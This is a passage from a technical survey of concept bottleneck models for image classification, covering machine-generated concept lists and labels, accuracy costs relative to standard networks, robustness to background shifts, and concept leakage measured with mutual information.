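Crowdworkers labelled 312 attributes in each of CUB's 11,788 photographs, which makes about 3.7 million labels. One recent CBM for ImageNet has 2,648 concepts, and labelling all of them in all 1.28 million training images would take 3.4 billion labels. X-rays have fewer relevant findings, but only radiologists can label them reliably. Since 2022, researchers have therefore used other models to choose the concepts and label the images. This makes labels cheap, but they can be wrong in ways that do not show up in the finished CBM's task accuracy.

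### Concept vectors from examples or text

The post-hoc CBM of Yuksekgonul and colleagues starts from a trained network and keeps its weights frozen. For each concept, the user supplies 50 images that show it and 50 that do not, and a linear classifier trained on the two sets gives a concept vector, as in TCAV. If *h* is the representation of a new image and *c* is the concept vector, the concept score is

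score = (*h* · *c*) / ‖*c*‖².

For *h* = (3, 1) and *c* = (0.6, 0.8), the score is (3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8)/1 = 2.6. A sparse linear layer then predicts the label from the scores. One simpler way to find the vector, listed in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), is to subtract the average representation of images without the concept from the average representation of images with it.

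The example images for a concept can come from a different dataset. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the eight concepts for their skin lesion classifier from a separate dermatology dataset, so nobody had to annotate the classifier's own training images. On CUB, an ordinary CBM needed 20 times as many annotations as their method to reach a similar accuracy.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues' second method needs no example images. It relies on CLIP, a pair of encoders trained on captioned images so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. CLIP's vector for the word "stripes" can serve as the concept vector for stripes, but only if the backbone is CLIP's image encoder. To choose the words, they looked up each class in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts such as "a cat has whiskers". They warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts such as blue-whitish veils.

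### Lists written by a language model

ConceptNet contains little information that distinguishes one sparrow species from another, so the next pipelines used GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) presents one called LaBo, which takes the class names and the training images as input. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, a second language model splits them into short phrases, and a program deletes any class names.

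LaBo then selects phrases that match only a few classes. For each phrase, it calculates the share *p* of the total similarity to the images that falls on each class, and sums *p* log *p* over the classes. With two species, a phrase with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 scores −0.33, which ranks it above a phrase with equal shares, at −0.69. A second term rewards variety, so a tenth version of "brown back" adds almost nothing. The concept score is CLIP's similarity between the image and the phrase, and training adjusts only the weights from concepts to classes. GPT-3 sometimes generated phrases for the wrong meaning of a class name. For the flower called bird of paradise, it described birds until Yang and colleagues adapted the prompt.

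Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) removed the need for a CLIP backbone in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*. They prompted GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They then discarded phrases longer than 30 characters, near-synonyms of class names, near-duplicates and phrases that CLIP did not match strongly with any training images.

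The next step trains one new unit per concept on top of any frozen backbone, with CLIP's scores as the target. For each concept, the program lists CLIP's scores and the unit's activations across all the training images. It rescales both lists to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, cubes every entry and measures the cosine similarity between the lists. Cubing turns 2 into 8 and 0.5 into 0.125, so the result depends mostly on the images that match the concept best. Oikarinen and colleagues dropped units whose similarity stayed below 0.45 on validation images, and ended up with 211 concepts for CUB and 4,505 for ImageNet, which no CBM had handled before. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) still uses two of the three prompts and several of the filters, now with GPT-4.

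### Labels from an object detector, names from a dictionary

*VLG-CBM* (2024) replaced CLIP's similarity scores with the output of Grounding DINO, an object detector that draws a box around anything in an image that fits a given phrase. If the detector finds a curved beak, the image gets a positive label for that concept. VLG-CBM drops phrases that the detector never finds, which should remove many non-visual ones. A concept layer then learns from these yes-or-no labels, much as in an ordinary CBM.

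De Santis and colleagues point out that the original pipeline looks for each concept only in images of the classes for which the language model listed it. If "curved beak" is listed only for cuckoos, every positive example is a cuckoo, and a unit that recognises cuckoos by any feature will fit the labels. They therefore use a corrected version that searches every image for every concept.

*Discover-then-Name* (2024), or DN-CBM, finds the concepts first and names them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder learns features from CLIP's representations of a general image collection. Each feature is then named with the word whose CLIP vector is closest to the feature's direction. These features form the bottleneck, and the same set can be used for many tasks. Such general features can fit a specialised task poorly. For a photograph of a great grey shrike, De Santis and colleagues found that the largest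 contributions in this model came from "colors", "kramer", "field", "beige" and "flea".

### Mechanistic CBM: concepts from a trained CNN

A list of concepts written in advance may include some that do not help predict the label, or that the network cannot learn from the available images. De Santis and colleagues avoid this in their Mechanistic CBM, published in March 2026, by taking the concepts from a CNN that has already learned the task. They built separate models for CUB, ImageNet and ISIC 2018, a collection of skin lesion images in seven diagnostic categories.

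De Santis and colleagues first trained a sparse autoencoder on the CNN's final representation. It had 512 features for CUB, with about eight active for a typical photograph, and 8,192 for ImageNet, with about 39 active. They then removed features that were never or rarely active. Reconstructions from the remaining features recovered 97% to 98% of the CNN's accuracy.

GPT-4.1, a multimodal language model from OpenAI, then used example images to propose a name for each feature. Its instructions ruled out class names, and a program merged names with nearly identical meanings. This left 278 concepts for birds, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet.

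Because an autoencoder feature may respond to something other than its proposed name, De Santis and colleagues use GPT-4.1 to label about 1,000 images for each concept. DN-CBM would instead use the features themselves as the bottleneck at this point. Up to 500 of the labelled images are those that activate the feature most strongly, and an equal number do not activate it at all. Half of the inactive images are chosen at random and half because they resemble the active ones. Each request contains a five-by-five grid of images to label and a second grid of the 25 images that activate the feature most, as a visual guide to what the name means. ImageNet needs about 2.6 million labels this way, less than a thousandth of the 3.4 billion needed to label every image for every concept.

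The last step trains two layers on top of the frozen CNN. A concept layer learns to predict GPT-4.1's labels, with a loss that skips image-concept pairs that have no label. A sparse linear classifier then learns to predict the class from the concept logits.

Labelling cost $0.14 per concept and naming cost $0.02, so the total was about $44 for birds, $12 for skin lesions and $424 for ImageNet. The corrected version of VLG-CBM would have needed about 300 days of GPU time to label ImageNet, so De Santis and colleagues left it out of that comparison.

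The table shows the ROC-AUC of the concept predictions, averaged over all concepts and over the worst-predicted tenth. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random image with the concept gets a higher score than a random image without it, so guessing gives 50%.

| | VLG-CBM (corrected), all | VLG-CBM (corrected), worst tenth | Mechanistic CBM, all | Mechanistic CBM, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
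| CUB | 62.03% | 45.60% | 90.04% | 79.05% |
| ISIC 2018 | 73.37% | 52.92% | 80.57% | 66.98% |
| ImageNet | not run | not run | 88.90% | 78.36% |

The gap is large, but the scores come from different tests. Each model had to predict its own concepts, as labelled by its own labeller, so a model that reproduced GPT-4.1's mistakes would still score well. The Mechanistic CBM's test may also have been easier, because it used only images that activated a feature strongly or not at all, which left out borderline cases. De Santis and colleagues conclude only that the concepts are learnable and internally consistent.

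The results also depend heavily on the labeller. Replacing GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, an open-weight model, lowered the averages to 74.49% for birds, 74.36% for skin lesions and 70.97% for ImageNet. Its names for features were vaguer, so more of them merged, and the ImageNet list shrank from 2,648 concepts to 1,768.

### Shorter lists, or no list at all

Few people will read through 2,648 concepts. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, October 2026) starts with a large general-purpose autoencoder, as DN-CBM does, but keeps only the features that a task needs. It first trains an unrestricted classifier, the teacher, on the same frozen encoder. It then adds concepts to the CBM one at a time until the CBM nearly matches the teacher or stops improving.

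Each round begins with the images on which the CBM's output differs most from the teacher's. Attribution maps show which regions of these images matter to the teacher but not yet to the CBM, and only features that are active there can join the list. Let *c* be a feature's activations on all the images, and *R* the part of the teacher's output that the CBM has not yet reproduced. The feature's score is

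score = ‖*c*ᵀ*R*‖ / ‖*c*‖.

With three images and one class, suppose *R* = (3, 0, 0). A feature active only on the first image, with *c* = (1, 0, 0), scores 3. A feature equally active on all three scores 3/√3 ≈ 1.73, so the first feature is added to the list.

On ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, the eleventh round added the concept of a toothed chain, which helped with chainsaws, and the fifteenth added small spheres, which helped with golf balls. The finished lists had 34 concepts on average for these ten classes, 166 for 102 kinds of flower and 447 for the seven kinds of skin lesion, where the teacher was weak. During the final training, the program repeatedly cuts the list off at a random point, so the classifier learns to work with the first few concepts. It reached 90% confidence on a photograph of a gorilla with two concepts, but needed 14 to reach 95% on a polar bear.

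The concepts are named last, when the list is short enough to name each one carefully. For example, an automated agent can edit an image to change an object's colour but not its shape, then check whether the feature still responds. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person also check the names. They warn that their method selects concepts based on their agreement with the teacher, so if the teacher relies on a shortcut, the CBM will too.

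In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (July 2026), Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues use captions instead of a list of concepts. A multimodal model writes several captions for each image, usually five, and a program replaces class names and broader group names with a neutral phrase such as "the object". A text classifier then predicts the class from the captions alone. To find the concepts afterwards, Cagliyan and colleagues delete phrases from the captions and measure how much the class's logit falls.

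A person can read everything the classifier receives, which is an advantage over a list of numbers. But the classifier is a deep network, so its phrase scores are post-hoc explanations, much like those from covering parts of an image. Despite the censoring, the captioning model can still recognise a cuckoo and mention a curved beak because cuckoos have one. Because the method replaces the image classifier, it cannot be used to explain an existing CNN.

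### Do machine-made labels match human ones?

Some concepts on these lists cannot be seen in a photograph. De Santis and colleagues found "warm to the touch" among the concepts a language model wrote for skin lesions. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) reports "loud, rasping voice" on the published bird lists for both label-free CBM and VLG-CBM. The same lists also included "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse", so filters and detectors do not catch everything. When a model scores a photograph for a rasping voice, the score can only reflect something visible that goes with it, such as the look of a crow.

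Debole and colleagues then tested the labels themselves, using lists of sensible concepts that already had human annotations. They compared three labellers: CLIP with a small classifier trained for each concept, Grounding DINO, and LLaVA, a small multimodal language model. The images were CUB photographs, celebrity faces and simple computer-generated scenes of coloured objects. In each table cell, the first number is precision, the share of the labeller's positive labels that were right, and the second is recall, the share of actual positives it found. Both are averages over concepts.

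| | Birds | Faces | Generated scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.32 / 0.30 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.64 |
| LLaVA | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.13 / 0.13 |

The poor results on generated scenes are surprising, because the concepts are as simple as "red wall". Debole and colleagues suspect that the images look too different from the ones these models were trained on.

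The high scores for birds may be misleading. The prompt for LLaVA began by naming the class of the image, and in this version of CUB every photograph of a species has the same labels. LLaVA could therefore label a cuckoo's beak correctly from the class name and its training data, without using the photograph. Grounding DINO may have had a similar advantage if Debole and colleagues kept VLG-CBM's original procedure, which searches for a concept only in images of particular classes.

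De Santis and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on CUB without this help. It labelled 25 photographs for each of 293 attributes, and they compared its labels with the crowdworkers'. It agreed with 65.91% of them when it had only the attribute's name, and with 69.46% when it also had the grid of example images. With one photograph per request instead of 25, agreement rose to 74.00%, but labelling ImageNet that way would cost about $9,250 and take months. These figures understate GPT-4.1's accuracy, because the crowdworkers' labels are noisy, but they are still low for labels meant to define what each concept score means.

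Poor concept labels do not necessarily hurt task accuracy, so they are easy to miss. In the generated scenes, where the task was to detect a red pill-shaped object, Label-free CBM achieved an F1 score of 0.96, close to the 0.99 of a CBM trained on the true concept labels. But its average AUC for the concepts was 0.31, compared with 0.99 for the CBM trained on true labels. An AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, so the exact value is hard to interpret, but the model's answers clearly did not come from correct concept scores.

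A small number of human labels may help a lot. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) combines an image-text model with expert labels for as little as 1% of the images. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates its own uncertainty, extends these labels to images with similar representations. The resulting concept predictions were more accurate than those of CBMs trained only on machine-made labels. The uncertainty estimates can also show which images an expert should label next.

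### A CBM with a standard CNN inside

The Mechanistic CBM for birds uses a standard backbone, a ResNet-18 that learned to recognise species without any concept labels. Only the last two layers are new. The model learns its features in the same way as a standard model but differs in how it computes the label from them.

Koh and colleagues concluded from their probes that it is better to train a network on the concepts people use than to hope to find them in it later. The Mechanistic CBM instead starts from whatever the network has learned and then matches names to it. Stammer and colleagues summarise a related argument from *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, which treats a CBM and a sparse autoencoder as the same kind of geometric object. Both describe an image by a set of directions in the representation. These directions come from human labels in a CBM and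 from a preference for few active features in an autoencoder.

Anyone who builds concepts from a network's own features must choose whether to keep each score faithful to the network or to the concept's name. In AnyBottle and DN-CBM, each score is the activation of a feature found in the encoder, but the feature's name is a guess. In a Mechanistic CBM, each score is trained to match labels for the named concept, so it may no longer match the feature the concept came from. The Mechanistic CBM is also a new classifier, so if it and the original CNN classify a photograph differently, its concept contributions explain only its own answer.

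Concepts found this way can still reveal what a CNN has learned to rely on. For one ImageNet photograph of a bridegroom, the concept "bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet" contributed the most in the Mechanistic CBM, at 4.07, while the man's suit, shirt and tie contributed only 1.62. Someone asked to list the features of a bridegroom might well leave out the bride, and a model that depends on her may fail when he is photographed alone.

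Conversely, the network may not have learned the concepts its users need. A CNN trained only on knee grades could combine bone spurs and joint narrowing into a single feature for "damaged joint", because the two often occur together. A CBM built from its features might then have one score where a radiologist needs two, so the radiologist could not correct the model's assessment of the spurs without also changing its assessment of the narrowing.

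## How much accuracy does the concept layer cost?

The accuracy a CBM loses by predicting through concepts ranges from zero on the knee x-rays to more than 18 percentage points for a bird classifier limited to about five concepts per species. Much of this variation comes from what researchers compare the CBM with and how many concepts they let it use.

### Does readability have to cost accuracy?

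Many practitioners expect the concept layer to reduce accuracy. According to *The Price of Interpretability* (2019), they hesitate to give up the accuracy of a black box and prefer to explain its predictions afterwards. A simple argument supports their expectation for CBMs. A standard model with the same layers could have the same weights as any CBM, and the concept loss only narrows the choice of weights. The best possible standard model therefore fits the species labels of the training photographs at least as well as the best possible CBM.

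A network with fewer restrictions may not be more accurate on new photographs, because it can also more easily learn accidental patterns in the training set. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Most of Rudin's evidence comes from structured data, where every input already has a meaning. For example, a few if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 factors.

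Rudin also argues that comparisons on a fixed dataset miss the main benefit of a readable model. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed problems in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin makes a weaker claim about images, that designers can build in "some forms of interpretability" without losing accuracy. A list of named concepts may or may not be one of those forms. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) finds no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but it finds that there is "almost always" one between accuracy and sparsity, especially in very small models. The sparsity trade-off applies to CBMs because they are easiest to read when they use few concepts.

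### The first comparison: birds and knees

Koh and colleagues compared their three training schemes with a standard model and with the multi-task network, which predicts concepts and labels side by side. For the knees, the table gives the root mean square error (RMSE) of the predicted grade, which runs from 0 to 3.

| | Birds: species wrong | Knees: RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 0.435 |
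| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Standard model | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Multi-task network | 16.2% | 0.425 |

On the bird task, the joint CBM makes 2.4 more mistakes per hundred photographs than the standard model, and the independent CBM makes 6.5 more. The joint model's higher accuracy comes with a drawback, because its training lets the species loss alter the concept scores. On the knee task, the joint and sequential CBMs have about 5% less error than the standard model, a bigger difference than the variation between training runs.

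The multi-task network helps separate the effect of the concept labels from the effect of the bottleneck. It learns from the same labels as a CBM but doesn't have to make its final prediction through the concepts. On birds, it beats the joint CBM by 3.7 points, which is a better estimate of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck itself. On knees, it achieves about two-thirds of the CBM's improvement over the standard model, so most of that improvement probably comes from the extra labels.

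On birds, the accuracy cost comes from requiring the layer's 112 numbers to match the listed concepts, not from squeezing the representation into that many numbers. Koh and colleagues also trained a standard model without the narrow layer, and its error was 17.3%, almost the same as that of the standard model with the layer. A longer list of concepts isn't always better. When they included the knee findings that were too rare to learn, the grade predictions got worse.

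The sequential knee CBM also matched a standard model trained on all 21,340 x-rays while using only about a quarter of them, or about 5,300. However, the CBM needs ten concept labels and a grade for each x-ray, so it used roughly 59,000 labels, compared with 21,340 grades for the standard model. Using fewer x-rays can still be worthwhile in medicine, where a new x-ray may require another procedure and a radiologist already has to look at each image. On birds, the joint CBM was only slightly more accurate than the standard model when data were scarce.

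### When a bottleneck should help

Koh and colleagues analysed a simple case to see when a CBM could be more accurate than a standard model. The input is a list of *d* random numbers. Each of *k* concepts is a weighted sum of these numbers plus noise with variance σ_C², and the label is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². The standard model is a linear regression from inputs to label. The independent CBM uses two regressions, one from inputs to concepts and one from true concepts to label.

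The noise sets a minimum error for both models. Excess error is whatever a model adds to that minimum because it has to estimate its weights from a limited number of examples, *n*. In a linear regression with many examples, this is about the number of weights times the noise variance, divided by *n*. For the standard model, that gives *d*(σ_Y² + σ_C²)/*n*. For the CBM, the first regression adds about *d*σ_C²/*n* to the error in the label, and the second adds at most about *k*σ_Y²/*n*. Dividing the CBM's total by the standard model's gives

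relative excess error ≤ ((*k*/*d*)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

Suppose there are a tenth as many concepts as inputs, the label noise has variance 1 and the concept noise has variance 0.1. The bound is then (0.1 × 1 + 0.1)/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.18, so the CBM has less than a fifth of the standard model's excess error. This is because it learns most of its weights from clean concept labels and needs the noisy label for only *k* of them. With the two variances swapped, the bound is (0.01 + 1)/1.1, or about 0.92, and the advantage almost disappears.

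A large cut in excess error can reduce total error only slightly. With 1,000 inputs, 100 concepts and 100,000 examples, the first set of variances gives an excess error of about 0.011 for the standard model and 0.002 for the CBM, on top of a minimum error of 1.1. The CBM's total error is therefore less than 1% lower. The difference is larger with fewer examples, which fits the result for a quarter of the x-rays.

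The bound cannot exceed 1, so in this setting a CBM with enough data never does worse than the standard model. This follows from assuming that the input affects the label only through the concepts. If the label also depended on something outside the listed concepts, the CBM would make errors that no amount of data could remove. The analysis also assumes *n* examples for each of the CBM's two regressions, so the CBM is trained on twice as many in total as the standard model.

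The knee dataset comes close to meeting the main assumption, but the bird dataset does not. Saralajew and colleagues' best classifier predicted the correct species only 37.5% of the time when given the crowdworkers' annotations for each photograph.

### Five concepts per answer

The bird CBM uses all 112 concepts for every species, and CBMs with machine-made lists may use thousands. A model with enough concepts can be accurate even when the concepts are random words, so accuracy is not very informative unless researchers also limit how many concepts the model uses. *VLG-CBM* introduced the number of effective concepts (NEC) for this purpose, defined as the average number of nonzero weights per class in the label predictor.

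De Santis and colleagues point out that when there are few classes, NEC limits the total number of concepts a model can use. With three classes and an NEC of 5, the limit is 15. But images of the same class can call for different concepts, even if each image needs only a few. ImageNet's pineapple images, for instance, include peeled pineapples and pineapples growing in a field.

They therefore propose the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which counts concepts separately for each image. A concept's contribution to a class is the absolute value of its logit times its weight. For each image and class, NCC counts the fewest concepts whose contributions make up at least 95% of the total, then averages the counts. If the contributions are 4, 3, 2, 0.6 and 0.4, the total is 10. The largest three add up to 9, short of the required 9.5, and the fourth brings the sum to 9.6, so the count is 4.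 Because the average covers all classes, the count for the predicted class may be higher.

De Santis and colleagues trained each label predictor with different sparsity penalties and compared the models at the same NCC. The table gives accuracy at an NCC of 5 and the average accuracy over six NCC levels from 5 to 30. The original CNN has no concepts, so the table lists one accuracy per dataset for it.

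| | Birds, NCC 5 | Birds, average | ImageNet, NCC 5 | ImageNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CNN | 76.67% | 76.67% | 76.15% | 76.15% |
| Mechanistic CBM | 73.70% | 74.18% | 72.18% | 73.64% |
| VLG-CBM (corrected) | 69.12% | 72.25% | not run | not run |
| Label-free CBM | 58.08% | 71.09% | 62.20% | 69.08% |
| DN-CBM (transformer) | 48.12% | 66.19% | 60.23% | 69.98% |
| DN-CBM (ResNet-50) | 38.21% | 48.98% | 46.71% | 57.24% |

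With about five concepts per class, the Mechanistic CBM loses 3.0 points of accuracy on birds, 4.0 on ImageNet and 6.6 on skin lesions (72.75% against 79.37%). These losses are small for such short explanations, and every other CBM in the comparison lost more. The Mechanistic CBM has an advantage because it takes its concepts from the original CNN, whereas five of DN-CBM's general-purpose concepts are rarely enough to identify a bird.

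Five concepts would be far too few for some other models. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) reports a CBM that used an average of 804 contributing concepts and performed almost as well as an optimised standard network. With 31 concepts, its performance fell to about 12%. This is an extreme case of the trade-off with sparsity, since a person could read through 31 contributions but hardly 804.

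### Learning from a standard model

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured larger accuracy losses with a frozen ResNet-50 on ImageNet100, which has 100 of ImageNet's classes, and Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene. GPT-3 generated the concepts from the class names, and an image-text model supplied the target scores.

| | ImageNet100 | Places365 |
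|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 91.30% | 47.33% |
| CBM | 82.27% | 33.64% |
| CBM with distillation | 85.47% | 35.44% |

The plain CBM loses 9.0 points of accuracy on ImageNet100 and 13.7 on Places365. Part of the reason may be that this CBM has to use its concepts. In many recent CBMs, both the concept encoder and the label predictor are single linear layers on a frozen backbone. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so with enough concepts such a model can act as an ordinary linear probe. Tapli and colleagues put a ReLU inside the concept encoder, which prevents this but also lowers accuracy.

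Distillation, which trains one model to imitate the outputs of another, called the teacher, recovered some of the lost accuracy. Here the teacher is the linear probe. A species or scene label gives only the correct class, but the teacher's output also shows which wrong classes are nearly right. To make this information more visible, distillation divides the logits by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 normally give probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At the temperature of 2 used for both datasets, they give about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

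In distillation, the loss penalises the label predictor for differing from the teacher as well as for missing the correct class. Distillation closed about a third of the accuracy gap on ImageNet100 but only an eighth on Places365. It changes only the weights that turn concepts into classes, so it adds no unnamed inputs. It also cannot recover information missing from the concept scores, which may explain why most of the gap remains.

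AnyBottle, which picks a short list of autoencoder features by comparing a CBM with a teacher, loses much less accuracy. Stammer and colleagues compared it with a small two-layer network on the same frozen encoder. AnyBottle's accuracy ranged from 2.2 points lower on skin lesions to 1.1 points higher on flowers, and was within 0.3 points of the network's on three of the other four datasets.

But AnyBottle solves an easier problem. It can use any feature that helps and names the features only at the end, so wrong names would not affect its accuracy. The CBMs in Tapli and colleagues' study had to predict scores for names that GPT-3 had generated in advance. This suggests that a few features can be enough for high accuracy, and that much of the accuracy loss comes from making those features match a given list of words.

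Accuracy also depends on the form of the concept scores. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) found in *CBM-Bench* that models with yes-or-no scores are often less accurate and harder to train. Stammer and colleagues' results were more mixed. With yes-or-no scores, AnyBottle's accuracy loss on skin lesions grew from 2.2 to 4.6 points, and it needed 335 concepts instead of 166 for the flowers. On ten dog breeds, however, the yes-or-no version was 2.1 points more accurate, with 89 concepts instead of 37.

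### Why published gaps are hard to compare

A better backbone can easily make up for the accuracy lost by adding a concept layer. Tapli and colleagues tested CBMs on ImageNet100 with four frozen backbones and different image-text models, which supply the target concept scores. The table shows the results for two of the image-text models, SigLIP and SAIL.

| Backbone | Linear probe | CBM with SigLIP | CBM with SAIL |
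|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.30% | 90.12% | 85.56% |
| DINOv2 | 92.72% | 91.74% | 89.28% |
| Franca | 94.10% | 93.68% | 88.40% |
| Perception Encoder | 96.56% | 96.14% | 93.56% |

On ResNet-50, the CBM loses 1.2 points of accuracy with SigLIP and 5.7 with SAIL, so the loss varies even on one backbone. With either image-text model, a CBM on the Perception Encoder is more accurate than a linear probe on ResNet-50. Someone who compared only those two results might conclude that concepts improve accuracy, but the backbones also differ.

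The same study makes one such uneven comparison on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, where its method reached 92.50% accuracy against 65.13% for Label-free CBM. Tapli and colleagues used the Perception Encoder but took the Label-free CBM figure from its original paper, so the 27-point difference reflects the backbone as well as the method. On Places365, their method's accuracy rose from 35.44% with ResNet-50 to 54.64% with their best pair of encoders, a bigger change than any gap between their CBMs and linear probes. For this reason, Stammer and colleagues report each CBM's distance from a black-box model on its own backbone and warn against ranking methods by raw accuracy.

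Even an accuracy gap measured on one backbone depends on the baseline. The loss of 2.4 points on birds is relative to a fully trained CNN, while the loss of 13.7 points on scenes is relative to a linear probe, so the two can't be compared directly.

The number of concepts can matter just as much. In De Santis and colleagues' results, Label-free CBM trails the original bird CNN by 18.6 accuracy points at an NCC of 5, but by only 5.6 on average over the six NCC levels. A paper that doesn't control the number of concepts could report the smaller loss while showing readers only the top five concepts.

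Results on CUB need extra caution because so many papers use the dataset. Saralajew and colleagues advise against reading much into differences in CUB accuracy because the concept annotations are so noisy. A CBM that gains a point or two of accuracy may be relying on cues to the species that none of its concepts describe.

### When the background changes

In all of these comparisons, the test images resemble the training images. To see what happens when they don't, Koh and colleagues built a dataset called TravelingBirds. They cut each CUB bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background, using one randomly chosen kind of place for each species. For example, all the black-billed cuckoos might appear on forest paths during training. Koh's team then shuffled the places for the test, so the cuckoos might appear in coffee shops.

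The standard model's species error was 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for both the joint and independent CBMs and 49.6% for the sequential CBM. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to concepts being shared across species. During training, a forest path perfectly predicts the cuckoo, but every concept belongs to at least ten species and so appears against at least ten kinds of background. The background therefore predicts "curved beak" much less reliably than it predicts "cuckoo".

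The CBMs were still wrong almost half the time, and they mislabeled about 7% of the concepts, compared with 3% on the ordinary photographs. That is roughly eight mistakes per bird instead of three or four. The comparison leaves out the multi-task network, so it doesn't show whether the protection came from the bottleneck or just from training on concept labels.

The test is deliberately artificial, since real habitats do not predict species perfectly and rarely change completely between training and use. Koh and colleagues call it a toy experiment and do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. A concept such as "perched on a twig", for example, would put information about the background into the bottleneck.

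*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) later found this problem in CBMs for Waterbirds, a similar dataset with two classes, waterbirds and landbirds, and only land or water backgrounds. Models whose lists included background concepts relied on them. Retraining a linear CBM with only bird concepts raised its worst-group performance by about 0.13 and its overall performance by 0.038. Deleting the background weights without retraining lowered performance on waterbirds over water by 0.532.

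Side channels can also make a CBM less robust. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) argue in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* that an unfamiliar image can produce unnamed values unlike any the label predictor saw in training. In their tests, even after they corrected every concept, a concept embedding model was much less accurate on noisy photographs than on clean ones, while an ordinary CBM was equally accurate on both.

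Their remedy, MixCEM, reduces the unnamed part of each concept's vector when the model is unsure about the concept. It multiplies that part by 1 minus the entropy of the concept probability, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 to 1. At a probability of 0.99 the multiplier is about 0.92, and at 0.5 it is zero. This relies on the model being less certain about unfamiliar images, as it was with the noisy bird photographs. A clear but misleading background behind a bird might not make the model less certain.

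The Waterbirds result is a small example of the process Rudin described, in which people read a model, find a fault and end up with a more accurate model. The researchers could see which concepts to drop because the list named the background. If a unit labelled "webbed feet" had learned to respond to water, removing the background concepts would have left that fault in place.

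## Do concept scores carry more information than their names say?

A concept score can be accurate and still contain other information that the label predictor uses. Researchers call this leakage. For example, a "webbed feet" score that responds to water can match its annotations on nearly every photograph. Someone who reads a "red wing" score of 0.98 will assume that it describes only the wing. If the score also encodes the species, the explanation leaves out part of what determined the label.

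### One bit in a red wing

Suppose a collection contains photographs of two species, A and B, that both have red wings. The true value of "red wing" is 1 for every photograph, so it can't distinguish the species. The encoder outputs 0.90 for every photograph of A and 0.98 for every photograph of B. Both scores correctly indicate a red wing, so concept accuracy is 100%, but a threshold at 0.94 separates the species perfectly.

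Information theory can put a number on this. The entropy *H*(*Y*) measures the uncertainty about a label *Y*, and for two equally likely species it is 1 bit. The mutual information between the label and another variable *S* is the amount of uncertainty that knowing *S* removes:

*I*(*S*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *S*).

The true concept removes none of the uncertainty about the species, so their mutual information is 0, while the score removes all of it and carries 1 bit. In a real model the two groups of scores would probably overlap. If the threshold picked the right species for 90% of the photographs of each, 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain, and the thresholded score would carry 0.53 bits.

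Espinosa Zarlenga uses mutual information to define two kinds of leakage. If *C*ᵢ is a true concept and *Ĉ*ᵢ is the model's score for it, then

task leakage means *I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *Y*), and

inter-concept leakage means *I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ).

If species A has a curved beak and species B a straight one, the red wing score has both kinds of leakage, because the beak shape can be predicted from it as well as the species. Both definitions subtract the information that the true concept already provides. So if red wings usually occur with black heads in a dataset, even a perfect wing score provides information about the head, but this does not count as leakage.

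*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses a slightly different measure, *I*(*Y*; *Ĉ* | *C*) = *H*(*Y* | *C*) − *H*(*Y* | *Ĉ*, *C*). This is how much the score reduces uncertainty about the label for someone who already knows the true concept. It also gives 1 bit for the red wings, but the two measures can disagree when the encoder makes mistakes. If mistakes remove half a bit of information about the species from a score and leakage adds half a bit, the score is as informative as the true concept. The inequality then shows no task leakage, but the conditional measure still detects it.

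Joint training rewards this kind of code. A label predictor that multiplies the concept score's distance from 0.94 by 100 produces a logit of 4 for the right species, which is a probability of 0.98, and the label loss falls from 0.69 to 0.02. Scoring A's wings at 0.90 instead of 0.98 raises the average concept loss by 0.04. With λ = 1, the code therefore lowers the total loss by about 0.63.

### Leakage without joint training

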